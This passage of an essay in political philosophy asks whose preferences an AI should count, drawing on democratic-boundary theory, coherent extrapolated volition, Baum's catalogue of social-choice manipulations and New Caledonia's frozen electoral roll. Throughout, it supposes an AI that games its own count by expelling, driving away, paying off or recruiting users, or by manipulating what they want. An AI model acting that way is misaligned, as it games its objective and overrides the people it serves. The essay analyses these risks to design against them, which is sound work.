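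On this view, a country's own fishing crews could vote on its quota, while foreign crews whose livelihoods depended on the same fish would have a right to have their interests publicly protected. Erman also distinguishes political autonomy from personal autonomy. A rich and influential person in an autocracy may control most of their own life and still have no share in making the laws. Missing one vote does not destroy political autonomy, because people exercise it over many decisions.

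Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties in even the best account of subjection to law. They suggest treating subjection as one way of being affected, which would make the principle of counting everyone subjected part of the principle of counting everyone affected.

Erman's division would require an AI's developers to protect outsiders' fundamental interests even if outsiders had no vote. But it also creates an incentive to control who falls into each group. An AI that moved people out of its jurisdiction would turn voters into outsiders, who could ask for protection but could no longer vote on the rules for how much they got.

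### When an AI governs its users

Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe can ignore the answer, so the answer does not govern them. The company's terms of use do govern users, because they restrict what users may do and let the company close accounts. On Beckman's account, users are subject to those terms and would have a say in them if the company were run democratically. That doesn't show that the company must be a democracy. Beckman notes that leaving a voluntary association is very easy, whereas leaving a state is hard, and on James's account the company needs only the consent of users who can easily leave. Users have a stronger claim to a vote if an employer makes them use the chatbot or if they would lose years of records by leaving.

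Suppose a government uses an AI to decide who receives housing support and what claimants must do to keep it. Some claimants could not pay their rent if they disobeyed, though nobody threatens them with violence. Abizadeh counts a threat as coercive if it leaves someone without an adequate range of options, even when it involves no force, and Miller agrees about such cases. The principle therefore applies. But the law behind the system also binds people who aren't claiming anything, including the taxpayers who fund it, so it doesn't follow that the AI should take its instructions from current claimants.

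Andrić observes that a judge's sentence binds the convicted person without a special vote, because a chain of authorisation runs from the voters through the legislature to the judge. The benefits system needs a similar chain. If it learned its aims from current claimants instead, it would be choosing whose preferences to follow, because each claim it refused would remove someone from that group.

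The clearest case is an AI with decisive power over a society, able to enforce its decisions on everyone and to stop anyone from leaving. Every resident is subject to it, including those as content as the happy servant. If its power covered the whole world, the demos would include every living person who could take part, and the all-subjected principle would reach nearly as far as Goodin's version of the all-affected principle.

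However, such an AI could steer a society without orders or threats, by deciding what news people see or which jobs exist. Abizadeh limits his argument to coercion but allows that other forms of power, such as ideological manipulation, may need justification too. Raz's condition of independence already covers manipulation. A principle meant for powerful AI systems would have to cover it too, or an AI could avoid the duty to give people a say by manipulating them instead of commanding them.

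An AI has less power over users who can leave without losing anything. They have little to fear from a bad decision, so they have a weaker claim to a vote. But because they can leave so easily, the AI can also more easily change who is counted. It could even pay dissatisfied users to leave, which would weaken their claim to a vote while they stayed and remove their preferences from the count once they left.

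### The 100 users as subjects

To test the principle, suppose the AI governs the town where the 100 users live. Plans A and B are now two sets of binding rules, and people who leave lose their homes. As before, 40 want A and 60 want B. In the table, everyone with a claim to a say gets an equal vote, voters foresee which plan will follow, and the outsiders have applied to enter.

| Decision | Result on Abizadeh's account | Result on James's account |
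|---|---|---|
| Expel 50 B-supporters | Rejected, 60 to 40 | Rejected, 60 to 40 |
| Choose a plan after they have gone | Plan A, 40 to 10 | Plan A, 40 to 10 |
| Let the 50 return | Accepted, 60 to 40 | Rejected, 40 to 10 |
| Admit 30 newcomers to the original town of 100 | Accepted, 70 to 60 | Rejected, 60 to 40 |
| Choose a plan once the newcomers have settled | Plan A, 70 to 60 | Plan A, 70 to 60 |

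Both accounts give the 50 a vote on their own expulsion, because the AI governs them when it orders them to leave. If it expels them anyway, they lose their say in the town's plan. Abizadeh would still give them a say in whether they may return, since the border keeps them out by force. That protects exiles, but it also lets outsiders vote themselves in. James's account protects the town from recruits, but it lets the people who remain keep the exiles out.

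Neither account deals well with people who leave without being told to. A clumsy sign-in page doesn't command or threaten anyone, so if the principle applies to each decision separately, no one has a claim to vote on the page's design. The all-affected principle does better here, if someone notices who would be driven away.

The governing party can therefore change who is entitled to a say by changing whom it governs. In 2016, Miller wrote of immigrants' claims to equal treatment that "the state could simply cancel its obligations by requiring them to leave". An AI could do the same to anyone whose preferences conflicted with its aims. It could also gain a voter by admitting someone and so making them subject to its rule.

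The principle needs a further rule on entry and exit, and giving the people concerned a vote isn't enough. If the 60 B-supporters wanted to expel the 40 A-supporters, all 100 could vote and the expulsion would pass by 60 to 40. Abizadeh would object, because he also requires that people take part on terms that respect their freedom and equality, which rules out an entrenched majority imposing its will on a minority. But this limit on majorities doesn't follow from counting everyone who is governed. A rule on exit would have to limit the grounds on which the AI may remove anyone, regardless of who votes for the removal.

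A rule on entry has to set when newcomers start to count, and states often do this with a residence period. If newcomers count from their first day, the AI can admit 30 A-supporters the day before a vote. If they must wait five years, the AI governs them for five years without giving them a say.

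## The case for fixing the membership in advance

If the list of members is fixed in advance, there is no need for rules about who joins or leaves, and nobody has to work out whom each decision affects or governs. Somebody still has to justify the list, and the usual starting point is a people that already exists.

### Starting from an existing people

The shortest justification for fixing the membership in advance is Joseph Schumpeter's view that every people must define itself. Schumpeter accepted that a devout society might disqualify dissenters, and that other societies might exclude people by sex or race, without ceasing to be democratic. Robert Dahl replied that the American South was plainly undemocratic towards the black people it kept from voting. Song finds a similar problem in Polity IV, a widely used index of democracy, which gives Switzerland the top score from the 1840s, more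 than a century before Swiss women could vote in national elections. A developer who accepted Schumpeter's view could choose any group as the people whose preferences an AI counts, even if that group were only the company's shareholders.

Song and Miller also start from existing peoples, but their reasons set conditions that a bad membership list would fail to meet. For Song, democracy requires members to have equal rights and a real chance to use them, which takes money, information and time. It also requires solidarity, meaning that members give some weight to one another's interests. Without it, they won't listen to opponents, compromise in the hope that others will do so later, or pay for programmes that help the worse off. The state is the main institution that protects these rights, and solidarity has mostly developed within it.

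The all-affected and all-subjected principles call for a new electorate whenever a decision affects or binds a different set of people. Song expects that most political argument would then be about who should have a say, leaving little room for the issues themselves. Representatives would not know whom they were acting for.

Miller adds an argument about influence. In a single vote, the majority usually gets its way and the minority gets nothing. Over many votes on different issues, the majority is made up of different people each time, so members can expect to win more often than not. This works only if membership is stable, and it fails if the same majority wins every time. Miller would therefore draw boundaries around people whose interests are closely connected, and redraw them where a population is permanently split. The 100-user service decides the same question every time, so with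 a fixed roll the 40 A-supporters would always lose. Splitting the service in two would help them more than any change to the count.

Neither of them argues that the membership should never change. States gain members through birth and naturalisation, and Song would let long-settled foreigners vote if this were compatible with political equality for existing citizens. Song also discusses a proposal from Miller's "Democracy's Domain" (2009), under which a country whose citizens are affected by another state's decisions could send representatives to speak, but not vote, in that state's legislature. The danger is that powerful states would let these representatives speak and then ignore them.

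Much of this case doesn't carry over to AI. Users who never meet have little solidarity, and a company doesn't provide courts or redistribute income. The argument about accountability carries over best. A representative who could replace the voters would not be accountable to them, and the same is true of an AI that can change who is counted among its users.

### What a fixed roll does to the incentives

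Arrivals and departures cannot change how many people on a fixed roll prefer each plan. The table compares this count with the share of people present who are satisfied, which rewards exclusion, and the number present who are satisfied, which rewards recruitment. It also includes a score that counts only the people on the roll who receive the plan they want. Each cell gives the winning plan and its score.

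| What the AI is scored on | Everyone stays | 50 B-supporters leave | 30 A-supporters join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share satisfied among those present | B, 60% | A, 80% | A, 54% |
| Number satisfied among those present | B, 60 | A, 40 | A, 70 |
| Votes of everyone on the roll | B, 60 | B, 60 | B, 60 |
| Number on the roll who receive the plan they want | B, 60 | A, 40 | B, 60 |

Neither of the two scores based on the roll rewards exclusion or recruitment, but they count people who leave differently. If the AI counts votes, it keeps plan B after the 50 have gone, but driving them out doesn't lower its score. If it counts people who receive the plan they want, driving them out lowers its score by 20 points, but once they have gone it should switch to plan A. A designer could use the votes to choose the plan and the second score to judge how the AI treats its users.

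The AI also needs to know what the absent members want. If it drops people who stop answering, the roll shrinks in practice and the AI again has a reason to exclude people. If it keeps their last answers, it will eventually follow wishes that nobody still has. If it keeps asking, it can try to change their minds. Only a roll that also fixes the members' preferences is uninfluenceable, meaning that nothing the AI does can alter what it is supposed to learn.

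A fixed roll also gives people a reason to recruit supporters before it closes. Someone who signed up 30 supporters of plan A the week before would secure that plan for as long as the roll lasted.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal of this kind in AI alignment fixes the membership as all living humans. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should start from what humankind would want if people could think about it under much better conditions.

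Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would fulfill his request but wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating a volition means working out such choices for much harder questions.

The AI first builds a model of each person's mind, then estimates what that person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the person they wish to be, and had spent longer growing up alongside everyone else. It also tracks how reliable each estimate is, and gives less weight to any that could easily have come out differently, contradicts the person's other wishes, or is so far from their present views that they couldn't understand it.

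Finally, the AI looks for wishes that cohere rather than taking a vote. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Preventing something takes less agreement than steering humanity towards a particular future. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop and call a programmer, or shut down.

Song objects to a worldwide demos because its members would be too many to know one another, follow the issues or feel that their votes mattered. These objections have less force here, since the AI studies the issues and simulates the discussion. But simulating the discussion also removes the ordinary democratic safeguard, because no living person has taken part in it or can check that it was fair.

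The membership list determines only who takes part in the first round. Yudkowsky wanted the result to be able to rewrite or replace the procedure, so that humanity would not be stuck with the programmers' mistakes. The first members could therefore vote to admit others or to remove them.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on a reference website about AI alignment, treats the proposal as too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI. It also adds a check, in case most people turn out, even on reflection, to want a world in which they may own and hurt artificial people:

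1. The AI extrapolates the volition of everyone alive.
2. It extrapolates the volition of the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contribution, and lets them accept or reject the first result but not edit it.
3. If they reject it, the AI repeats the first step without those parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power.
4. If the contributors reject the new result as well, the AI shuts down or follows a fallback agreed in advance.

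The argument for the third step is that people who would exclude others at will can't fairly complain of being excluded. But the step still stops counting some of humanity's wishes because of their content, and the contributors decide when this happens. A developer who can reject humanity's first answer and ask again with a narrower group still has part of the power that fixing the membership was meant to remove.

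### Why only living humans?

"Everyone alive" is an imprecise category. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether the base, the set of people whose volitions the AI extrapolates, includes embryos, people with severe dementia and people in a permanent vegetative state. He also asks whether each half of a split brain gets its own weight, and whether to include the dead, the unborn, animals, digital minds and extraterrestrials. He suggests, as one option, starting with the adults alive when the AI is created and letting their extrapolated wishes decide whether to enlarge the base.

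Arbital gives three reasons for leaving out other mammals. First, including them might be a mistake, and if it isn't, people's extrapolated wishes can add them later. Second, animals' extrapolated wishes might be alarming, since the animals might choose to become gods and rule over other suffering animals. The third reason is fairness among humans. People who care about animals can use their own share of influence to protect them, and programmers have no particular reason to favour those people by giving animals shares as well.

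As Arbital acknowledges, the first two reasons would equally justify extrapolating only the project's contributors. The contributors too might be making a mistake by including everyone else, and might not like what everyone else turned out to want. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third reason, which is political. Living humans, unlike animals and the dead, can support the project, oppose it or fight over it. "Everyone alive" is also a Schelling point, an answer people can settle on without negotiating because each expects the others to choose it.

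One reader commented on the article that there are many such answers. A rich person might propose weighting people by their present influence, a traditionalist might include everyone who has ever lived, and a parent of many children might include future generations. Equal shares would also sharply reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs, which could provoke the conflict that equal shares are meant to avoid.

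The political argument is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the list. Arbital would include small children and uncontacted tribes, who can't support or oppose anything, partly because ignoring powerless people is unkind and partly because they will live in the future that the AI shapes. Both reasons apply to a child born the day after the membership is fixed, and the second applies to many animals.

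### Depending on human goodwill

Moret argues in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* that counting only humans leaves every other being capable of suffering dependent on how much humans turn out to care. Moret compares this to counting only men, or only the chief executive of the company that builds the AI. Men might, after enough thought, give women's interests equal weight, but few people would accept that as a reason to leave women out.

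Moret thinks animals and digital minds would be in greater danger than women under the men-only roll. Humans care most about those who resemble them, and already inflict enormous suffering on farmed animals for small benefits. Digital minds would be easy to copy, and it might be hard to tell whether they were suffering. An AI could create vast numbers of them as parts of its own software or as characters in simulations.

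An AI that follows only human wishes could still protect animals, because those wishes can include care for them. Arbital describes a model in which people's extrapolated wishes bargain like members of a parliament, and each person can use most of their influence on the issues they care about most. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, so a small group strongly opposed to it should prevail.

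Giving determined minorities this much power also has risks. In a correction added in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with a case in which a random member becomes dictator if bargaining fails. Suppose 1% of people truly want to make everyone else's lives hell, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For everyone else, the expected value of a random dictator is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, which is slightly worse than no future at all. They would give up almost anything to avoid it, so the 1% could dictate the terms. Yudkowsky agrees that this rules out using a random dictator as the fallback.

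How far the reply succeeds depends on how reflection would change people. Factory farming is evidence about humans as they are now, but the procedure relies on what they would want with more knowledge and time. Still, someone confident that reflection would lead humans to protect animals has little reason to fear including animals as members. Moret similarly argues that if it matters that animals are excluded, membership must affect the outcome, so animals can't be expected to receive equal consideration without it.

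Moret would instead include every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences. New minds would join when they came into existence. At each moment, the AI would follow the extrapolated wishes of those who already existed, including their wishes about whom to create.

Moret rejects a simpler rule, under which the AI would satisfy whoever existed after it acted, because the AI could then fill the world with minds that were easy to please. Moret's version lets the existing members, rather than the AI, decide whom to create, and they would know that anyone they created would soon share their power. But in the 100-user service, the 60 B-supporters could vote to create 30 more people who want B, after which B would win by 90 to 40. Moret trusts extrapolated members not to do this, but the rule itself doesn't prevent it.

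Moret is unsure whether anyone should try to build this system. An AI designed to value digital minds might create huge numbers of them while misjudging how much they suffer. People who want only humans counted might also resist so strongly that animals end up worse off than if nobody had tried to build it.

### People who arrive too late

Fixing the roll leaves out humans too, and more of them every year. If the service replaces 10 of its 100 original users each year, half the people it serves are off the roll after five years, and all of them after ten. A roll of everyone alive today would take longer to go out of date, but in about 120 years almost nobody living under the AI would be on it.

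Yudkowsky accepts that future people may vastly outnumber the living, but thinks at least some of the key decisions should be made by the living, whose minds contain the values from which later values will grow. Extrapolation is meant to anticipate what later generations would regret. This protects them as a conscientious trustee would, but gives them no way to object if the extrapolation is wrong.

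The first members could choose whether to admit their successors, as each generation of citizens does. But newcomers would then depend on the members' goodwill, as animals do. Making admission automatic at birth or after some years of residence would be fairer, but it would bring back the incentive to recruit.

### People who were killed before the count

Baum points out that a list of living people also reflects past killings. Indigenous peoples were once the only inhabitants of the Americas and are now a small minority there. Without genocide, they would make up a much larger share of the world's population, and perhaps a large majority in the Americas. Nobody knows the exact difference, partly because imported diseases might have killed many of them even if the colonists had meant no harm.

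Past killings of Indigenous peoples affect which values are counted as well as which people. According to Baum, Indigenous peoples tend to place more value on nonhumans and future generations for their own sake. The reply to Moret relies on humans who care about animals, and the reply about the unborn relies on humans who care about their descendants. The killings left fewer people who would press both causes, and extrapolating from the survivors' wishes doesn't recover what the dead wanted.

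An AI that makes no allowance for past killings accepts, in Baum's words, a principle of "might makes right". Keeping people on the list of those counted after they die would remove the reward for killing them once the list is fixed, but it can't undo earlier killings. Giving survivors extra weight might partly make up for those, but someone would have to decide which historical wrongs counted and by how much. The people on the list can't settle that neutrally, because who belongs on it is in dispute.

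### New Caledonia's frozen roll

New Caledonia, a French territory in the South Pacific, closed its electoral roll partly to limit the effects of past colonisation. France annexed the islands in 1853, and disease, war and settlement eventually made the indigenous Kanak people a minority, about 41% of the population in 2019. Some of the settlement was deliberate. In 1972 the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, wrote that France could avoid indigenous demands for independence in the long run only if people from outside the Pacific formed a majority.

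After years of violence, the Nouméa Accord of 1998 gave New Caledonia more self-government and promised a vote on independence. It also restricted voting in provincial elections to established residents, so that new arrivals from France could not outvote the Kanak. The two sides then disagreed about whether people who came later could qualify after ten years. In 2007 France amended its constitution to rule this out, broadly limiting the provincial roll to people who had settled by November 1998 and their descendants.

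The rule excluded about 8,000 people in 1999, or 7.5% of those who could vote in French national elections there. By 2023 it excluded about 42,000, or nearly one in five, including some who had been born in the territory.

In May 2024 France's National Assembly approved a constitutional amendment that would have added about 25,000 voters to New Caledonia's electorate by admitting people born there and those who had lived there for ten years. Many Kanak saw this as another attempt to outnumber them. Fourteen people died in the riots that followed, which caused about €2 billion in damage. President Emmanuel Macron suspended the amendment in June, and the government abandoned it in October.

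In July 2025 negotiators at Bougival, near Paris, agreed on a plan to create a State of New Caledonia within France and gradually open the roll. The FLNKS, the main pro-independence alliance, rejected the plan the next month. At the end of 2025 the frozen roll was still in force, and the French parliament had postponed the provincial elections to June 2026 at the latest.

The freeze worked as its supporters wanted, because moving to New Caledonia no longer gave people a vote in provincial elections. But the share of people excluded rose by about half a percentage point a year, which strengthened the case for opening the roll and meant that opening it would add more voters. An AI service with a frozen roll would face the same problem sooner, because its users come and go much faster than an island's residents.

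## Limit what counted preferences may decide

If an AI counts everyone it affects, it can recruit people. If it counts everyone it governs, it can expel people and end their say. A fixed list of members shuts out more people every year. Another approach is to accept that any membership rule will have gaps, and to limit what the members' preferences can decide. Constitutions often limit voters this way, letting a majority set the tax rate but not enslave the minority.

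Such limits would matter even with a perfect membership rule, because the town's 60 B-supporters could still vote to expel the other 40 residents.

### A catalogue of manipulations

Baum defines manipulation as any action that changes a society's combined values so that the resulting choice suits whoever took the action. He sorts manipulations by whether they change who is counted (standing), how values are measured or how they are combined, and by whether they alter the system's design or happen once it is in use.

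| | In the system's design | Once the system is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Give standing only to allies; hack the system to add or remove members | Kill rivals, frighten them away from voting or tell them the wrong election day; influence who has children |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions; restrict the answers on offer | Force rivals to assimilate; spread propaganda; vote tactically |
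| Aggregation | Gerrymander, by grouping people so that favoured values win | None, because Baum treats any change to the counting procedure as a change of design |

Most of these come from human politics. The Ku Klux Klan, for example, used violence to keep Black Americans from voting, and many countries have sterilised people by force to shrink particular groups.

The people who build an AI can most easily steer its decisions. Several rules for each choice are defensible, so a designer can work out which combination gives the result they want and then defend it on principle. If plan A's supporters cared more about the choice, a designer who wanted plan A could weight votes by stakes, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose, while one who wanted plan B could insist on one vote each. Respected philosophers have defended both rules. Outsiders can hack the system, trick its designers, or feed it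 doctored data so that it misjudges who has standing or what they value.

Some manipulation is welcome, such as teaching ethics, which changes people's values, or helping people get to the polls, which changes whose values count. Baum points out that his own article may change some readers' values. A ban on every action that shifts the result of counting preferences would therefore forbid much ordinary public debate.

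A ban on manipulation would also miss accidental changes, such as the loss of 50 B-supporters to a clumsy sign-in page.

### The country that kills its rivals

Baum imagines a world of two countries, one of which invests in AI research and the other in weapons. The first country builds a very powerful AI and, wishing to be fair, designs it to follow the values of all living humans. The second country then kills everyone in the first. The AI still follows the values of all living humans, who now all belong to the second country.

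The AI has not malfunctioned or been hacked. Its builders made this possible by fairly counting the preferences of people in the second country, who then only had to get rid of everyone else for the AI to follow them alone. If the AI had followed only its builders, killing them would have left it with nobody to follow.

Baum expects the general prohibition on murder to limit killing people to change who is counted, and usually only states can kill on the scale required. But a state that expected a rival's AI to determine the future might see an attack as the lesser evil. It might also miscalculate. Governments had considered nuclear war for decades before scientists discovered nuclear winter, which would threaten the attacker too. This thought experiment does not estimate how likely such an attack is.

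### Three tests for a bad manipulation

Designers who want to stop bad manipulations without forbidding good ones need a way to tell them apart. Baum offers three tests:

- **Approval:** does the society's existing process of collective choice support the manipulation or oppose it?
- **Procedure:** does the manipulation give that process a better or a worse rule for standing, measurement or aggregation?
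- **Outside ethics:** is the manipulation good or bad according to a moral theory that doesn't rest on collective choice?

The campaign for women's suffrage does well on the procedure test if a good electorate includes both sexes. Stopping eligible people from voting does badly, because the count misses people who are still members. But killing them comes out as neutral if standing belongs to all living adults, because the dead have no standing and a count without them is complete. By this test, it is worse to keep a voter from the polls than to kill the voter. Similarly, if a service counts its current users, the count is faulty when it misses a current user's ballot, but not when it leaves out someone who is no longer a user.

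The approval test does better where a society has collectively chosen to outlaw killing. In an authoritarian country, where laws weren't chosen collectively, the test has no such choice to apply, so only ethics from outside social choice can condemn the killing. The approval test would also allow the 60 B-supporters to expel the other 40. Baum concludes that AI ethics shouldn't rely exclusively on social choice.

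Baum argues that asking the society itself which manipulations it objects to would be circular, because a standard for manipulation helps determine what the society's combined values are. Asking the population as it stood before the manipulation avoids the most obvious form of this circularity. But someone must still choose the date and accept everything that happened earlier, including past killings, as part of the starting point.

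### Counting welfare instead of preferences

One of Baum's remedies is to give the AI a moral theory that doesn't depend on what people value, such as a utilitarianism that maximizes happiness. Killing people who were enjoying life reduces total happiness regardless of how they would have voted, so the AI can treat it as a loss without a rule for who is counted.

Suppose again that a user's preferred plan is worth 10 units of welfare to them, the other plan is worth 6, and no service is worth 0. Plan B gives the original 100 users 840 units in total, and plan A gives them 760. If 50 B-supporters leave, the AI can provide at most 460 units, by choosing plan A, so an AI that maximises total welfare has a strong reason to keep them. An AI that maximises average welfare among those present has no such reason, because their leaving raises the average from 8.4 to 9.2.

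Maximising the total has the opposite fault. If 30 newcomers who want A join, plan A yields 1,060 units, more than the original users ever had, even though the 60 B-supporters are worse off than before. The world's total doesn't rise if the newcomers were equally happy elsewhere, but it does if they are newly created, so the AI has a reason to create contented beings. Digital minds might take the fewest resources to produce. Baum also notes that someone could manipulate a happiness-based system by altering how much sentient beings can feel.

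Baum's other remedy is a hybrid in which the AI would mainly maximise total welfare, but would let people choose collectively wherever their choice didn't significantly reduce it. How much freedom this leaves depends on the meaning of "significantly". If the 100 users had voted for plan A, they would have given up about 9.5% of the possible welfare. The AI would let that vote stand if it tolerated losses of up to 10%, but would overrule it if the limit were 5%.

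The hybrid protects the 50 B-supporters from expulsion, but it does little for them once they have gone for good, because both the vote and the welfare total then favour plan A. The hybrid also doesn't protect anyone from recruitment, since the newcomers raise the total and win the vote.

A fixed prohibition, such as a rule against removing anyone because of their preferences, avoids part of this problem because it gives the AI no quantity to increase, and so no reason to create anyone.

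### Rights that no vote confers

The political theorist Laura Valentini gives a reason to think that some prohibitions don't need to be approved by a vote. In *Who Should Decide?*, she treats democracy as a family of institutions, including universal suffrage and free elections, and argues that people have reason to adopt it because it serves equality, peace, security and basic rights. If basic rights help justify voting, they don't depend on how a vote turns out.

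Valentini gives the example of someone who insists on entering her apartment. She or the police may keep the intruder out by force, even though the intruder had no say in the decision. A collective decision likewise counts only if it respects people's rights.

The natural objection is that people disagree about what their rights are, and those who will have to obey should help decide. Valentini doubts that voting preserves the autonomy of an outvoted minority, which still has to obey a view of rights it thinks is mistaken. Voting does express people's equal status and give them a sense of ownership, but these goods compete with others, such as stability.

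Having a vote doesn't always justify the result, either. Suppose a neighbourhood holds a referendum on an expensive scheme to beautify its streets, and one resident doesn't care about it and never votes. Valentini thinks it doesn't follow that the resident must help pay. By the same reasoning, an AI couldn't justify whatever it did to its users by pointing out that they all had a chance to give feedback.

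Valentini also uses her own experience to test the usual membership principles. As an Italian living in Britain in 2016, she could vote neither in the referendum on leaving the European Union nor in the American presidential election. She thought the American result mattered more to her and was harder to escape, yet she felt more aggrieved about the referendum. This was partly because Britain could easily have let long-term residents vote, while a worldwide vote for president was impossible. She had also moved to Britain on the understanding that she would keep her rights as an EU citizen. When people change the terms of a contract, everyone bound by it should take part, or the change should not affect the rights of those left out.

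These are one person's intuitions, and Valentini admits that the contract argument is open to dispute because every member state had always been free to leave. Still, the principle suits a service whose population changes. An AI could honour the terms on which each person joined, no matter who later formed the majority, without first having to decide who belongs to the demos.

### Following norms instead of a total

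*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes dropping combined preferences as the target entirely. People's reported preferences may not track their welfare or what is morally acceptable, and people often build preferences on the spot from deeper values and reasons. Finding the best option for everyone's combined preferences is also computationally intractable, and people may gain by misreporting what they want.

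They propose that each AI follow norms suited to its social role, such as the role of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake negotiate those norms. For the 100-user service, a norm might require the AI to give notice before changing plans and to help anyone the change would drive away. The norm would stay the same whether 40% or 80% of users wanted plan A. If there were many AIs, each following its own norms, anyone who captured one of them would also gain less.

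The difficulty is deciding who has a stake. If the norms need everyone's agreement, removing one person who objects may be enough to change the outcome, whereas under majority rule the first 19 B-supporters could leave without changing the plan. Agreed norms can protect people against later changes in the population, but only if nobody has rigged the group that negotiates them.

### What developers have published

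Some developers already set limits that users can't override. In October 2026, OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, and announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the guidance around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as making people better able to understand, choose and act for themselves.

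In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI commits to keeping humanity in control of how people use and shape AI. It rules out using its models for genocide or persecution, for "targeted or scaled exclusion", or for eroding participation in civic processes. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared this version with a newer one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the "red lines" unchanged.

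These red lines cover much of the violence and voter suppression in Baum's catalogue. They apply less well to changes in an AI's own feedback population. If half the users drift away and the company retrains the model on those who remain, nobody has used the model to exclude anyone. The new Spec's principle on controlling side effects is relevant to accidental changes. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI moved this principle from the root level, which users can't override, to a level where they can, though this may change little in practice.

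The new Spec also warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". The model may help people reflect, but it shouldn't treat its forecast of what they will decide as a decision they have made. This is hard to reconcile with coherent extrapolated volition, in which the AI acts on such a forecast.

Anthropic takes a different approach with its Claude models. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic says a long description of the values and behaviour it wants from Claude is a crucial part of training. That description, *Claude's Constitution*, describes itself as "the final authority" on Anthropic's vision for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. A model with good judgment might notice an unforeseen way of losing users that a list of forbidden acts omits, but outsiders can check a rule more easily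 than a character.

Publishing principles does not guarantee that a model will follow them. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models did not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Anthropic accepts that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

### The democratic reply

Nobody elected those who write limits like these. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which its customers direct the models. The company favours AI that more people can "help shape" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026), and in the 2025 Spec it promised to keep updating the text in response to feedback from users around the world. This gives users some influence, but it also means that a change in who uses the products could eventually alter the limits. Anthropic credits several Claude models as contributors to its constitution, so AI systems have helped write the document that shapes their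 successors.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines the case for letting the people affected choose the constraints. Its co-author is Kevin Baum, not Seth Baum, who compiled the catalogue. If we could show which constraints were right, that would justify imposing them. But reasonable people disagree about morality, and even about whether moral questions have correct answers. Supporters of democratic alignment would therefore justify the constraints by giving everyone affected a say instead of by proving them right.

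Their argument is strongest when people can't avoid the AI. Suppose a personal assistant refuses to buy meat. A user who can easily buy it elsewhere is no more coerced than a customer of a vegan supermarket. But if everyone has to shop through that assistant, the people who chose its values have restricted everyone else's freedom.

Another democratic argument relies on the wisdom of crowds. If each of 101 voters independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum point out that voters are rarely so independent, that experts could apply the same reasoning to a vote among themselves, and that it assumes a right answer exists. A majority vote also loses its value as evidence if an AI has driven away the voters who would have disagreed.

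A democratic process needs constraints too. Equal votes and open discussion are moral commitments that some affected people may reasonably reject, and a vote can't justify the rules that give it authority. Steingrüber and Baum call this the bootstrapping problem. They also worry that people who disagree deeply will agree only on rules too weak to restrain an AI. Experts have some ways to act under moral doubt. The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a rule that weights each moral theory and picks the action with the highest weighted score, but someone has to justify that rule as well.

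Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgment with public participation, along with safeguards against AI monopolies. Those safeguards could greatly affect how many of the 100 users get the plan they want. If the 50 B-supporters who leave can move to a rival service that runs plan B, 90 of the original 100 get their preferred plan, up from 60. If they leave and there is no rival, only 40 do.

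Supporters of democracy and their critics both have reason to accept a rule against removing people because of their preferences. Supporters need it because equal votes mean little if someone may kill or expel the voters, and critics can defend it on grounds of welfare or rights. Deciding whom the rule protects raises the familiar questions about embryos, animals and digital minds, but the answers matter less here because developers can protect a being without giving it a vote. The rule doesn't help when people are added. If newcomers change the result to plan A, nobody has been removed, and someone still has to decide whether the newcomers should have a vote.

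## Does changing the electorate pay? Models and cases from human politics

How much protection a membership rule needs depends on how often people would benefit from changing the membership, and on whether rules can stop them. Politicians have long had the motive and the means to change the electorate, so their record offers some evidence.

During the First World War, a British officer asked the mayor of Boston, James Michael Curley, for permission to recruit in the city. Curley, who championed the poor Irish and loathed the Protestant elite of English descent, told him to "take every damn one of them". *The Curley Effect* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2005) names a wider strategy after him, in which a politician adopts harmful policies that drive opponents away so that supporters make up more of the electorate.

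### How a mayor can gain from a poorer city

Glaeser and Shleifer imagine a city with two groups of voters, Irish and English, and an Irish mayor. The mayor chooses q, the tax each English resident pays for the benefit of the Irish. (Giving the English worse public services would have the same effect.) Some of the money is wasted, and only a fraction τ reaches the Irish. If there are π English voters for every Irish one, each Irish resident receives τπq.

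People in both groups move in or out of the city until life there is as good for them as life elsewhere, so when the tax rises, some of the English move to the suburbs and π falls.

Voters judge the mayor on group loyalty, on what the tax gave or cost them, and on personal tastes that vary at random. The mayor wants the largest expected share of the vote against a challenger who may come from either group. If personal tastes are spread evenly, a small tax raises that share when

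−π′v₀ / [π(1 + π)] > (1 − τ)v₁′ / [2(1 − p)]

Here −π′ is how fast the ratio of English to Irish falls as the tax rises, v₀ is the strength of group loyalty, v₁′ is how strongly voters react to gains and losses from policy, and p is the chance that the challenger is Irish. The left side reflects what the mayor gains from a changed electorate. The right side reflects the support he loses because the tax takes more from the English than it gives to the Irish. The tax therefore helps the mayor when the English leave readily, group loyalty is strong and little money is wasted. It never helps him if the challenger is certain to be Irish, because English voters then have no group reason to prefer the challenger.

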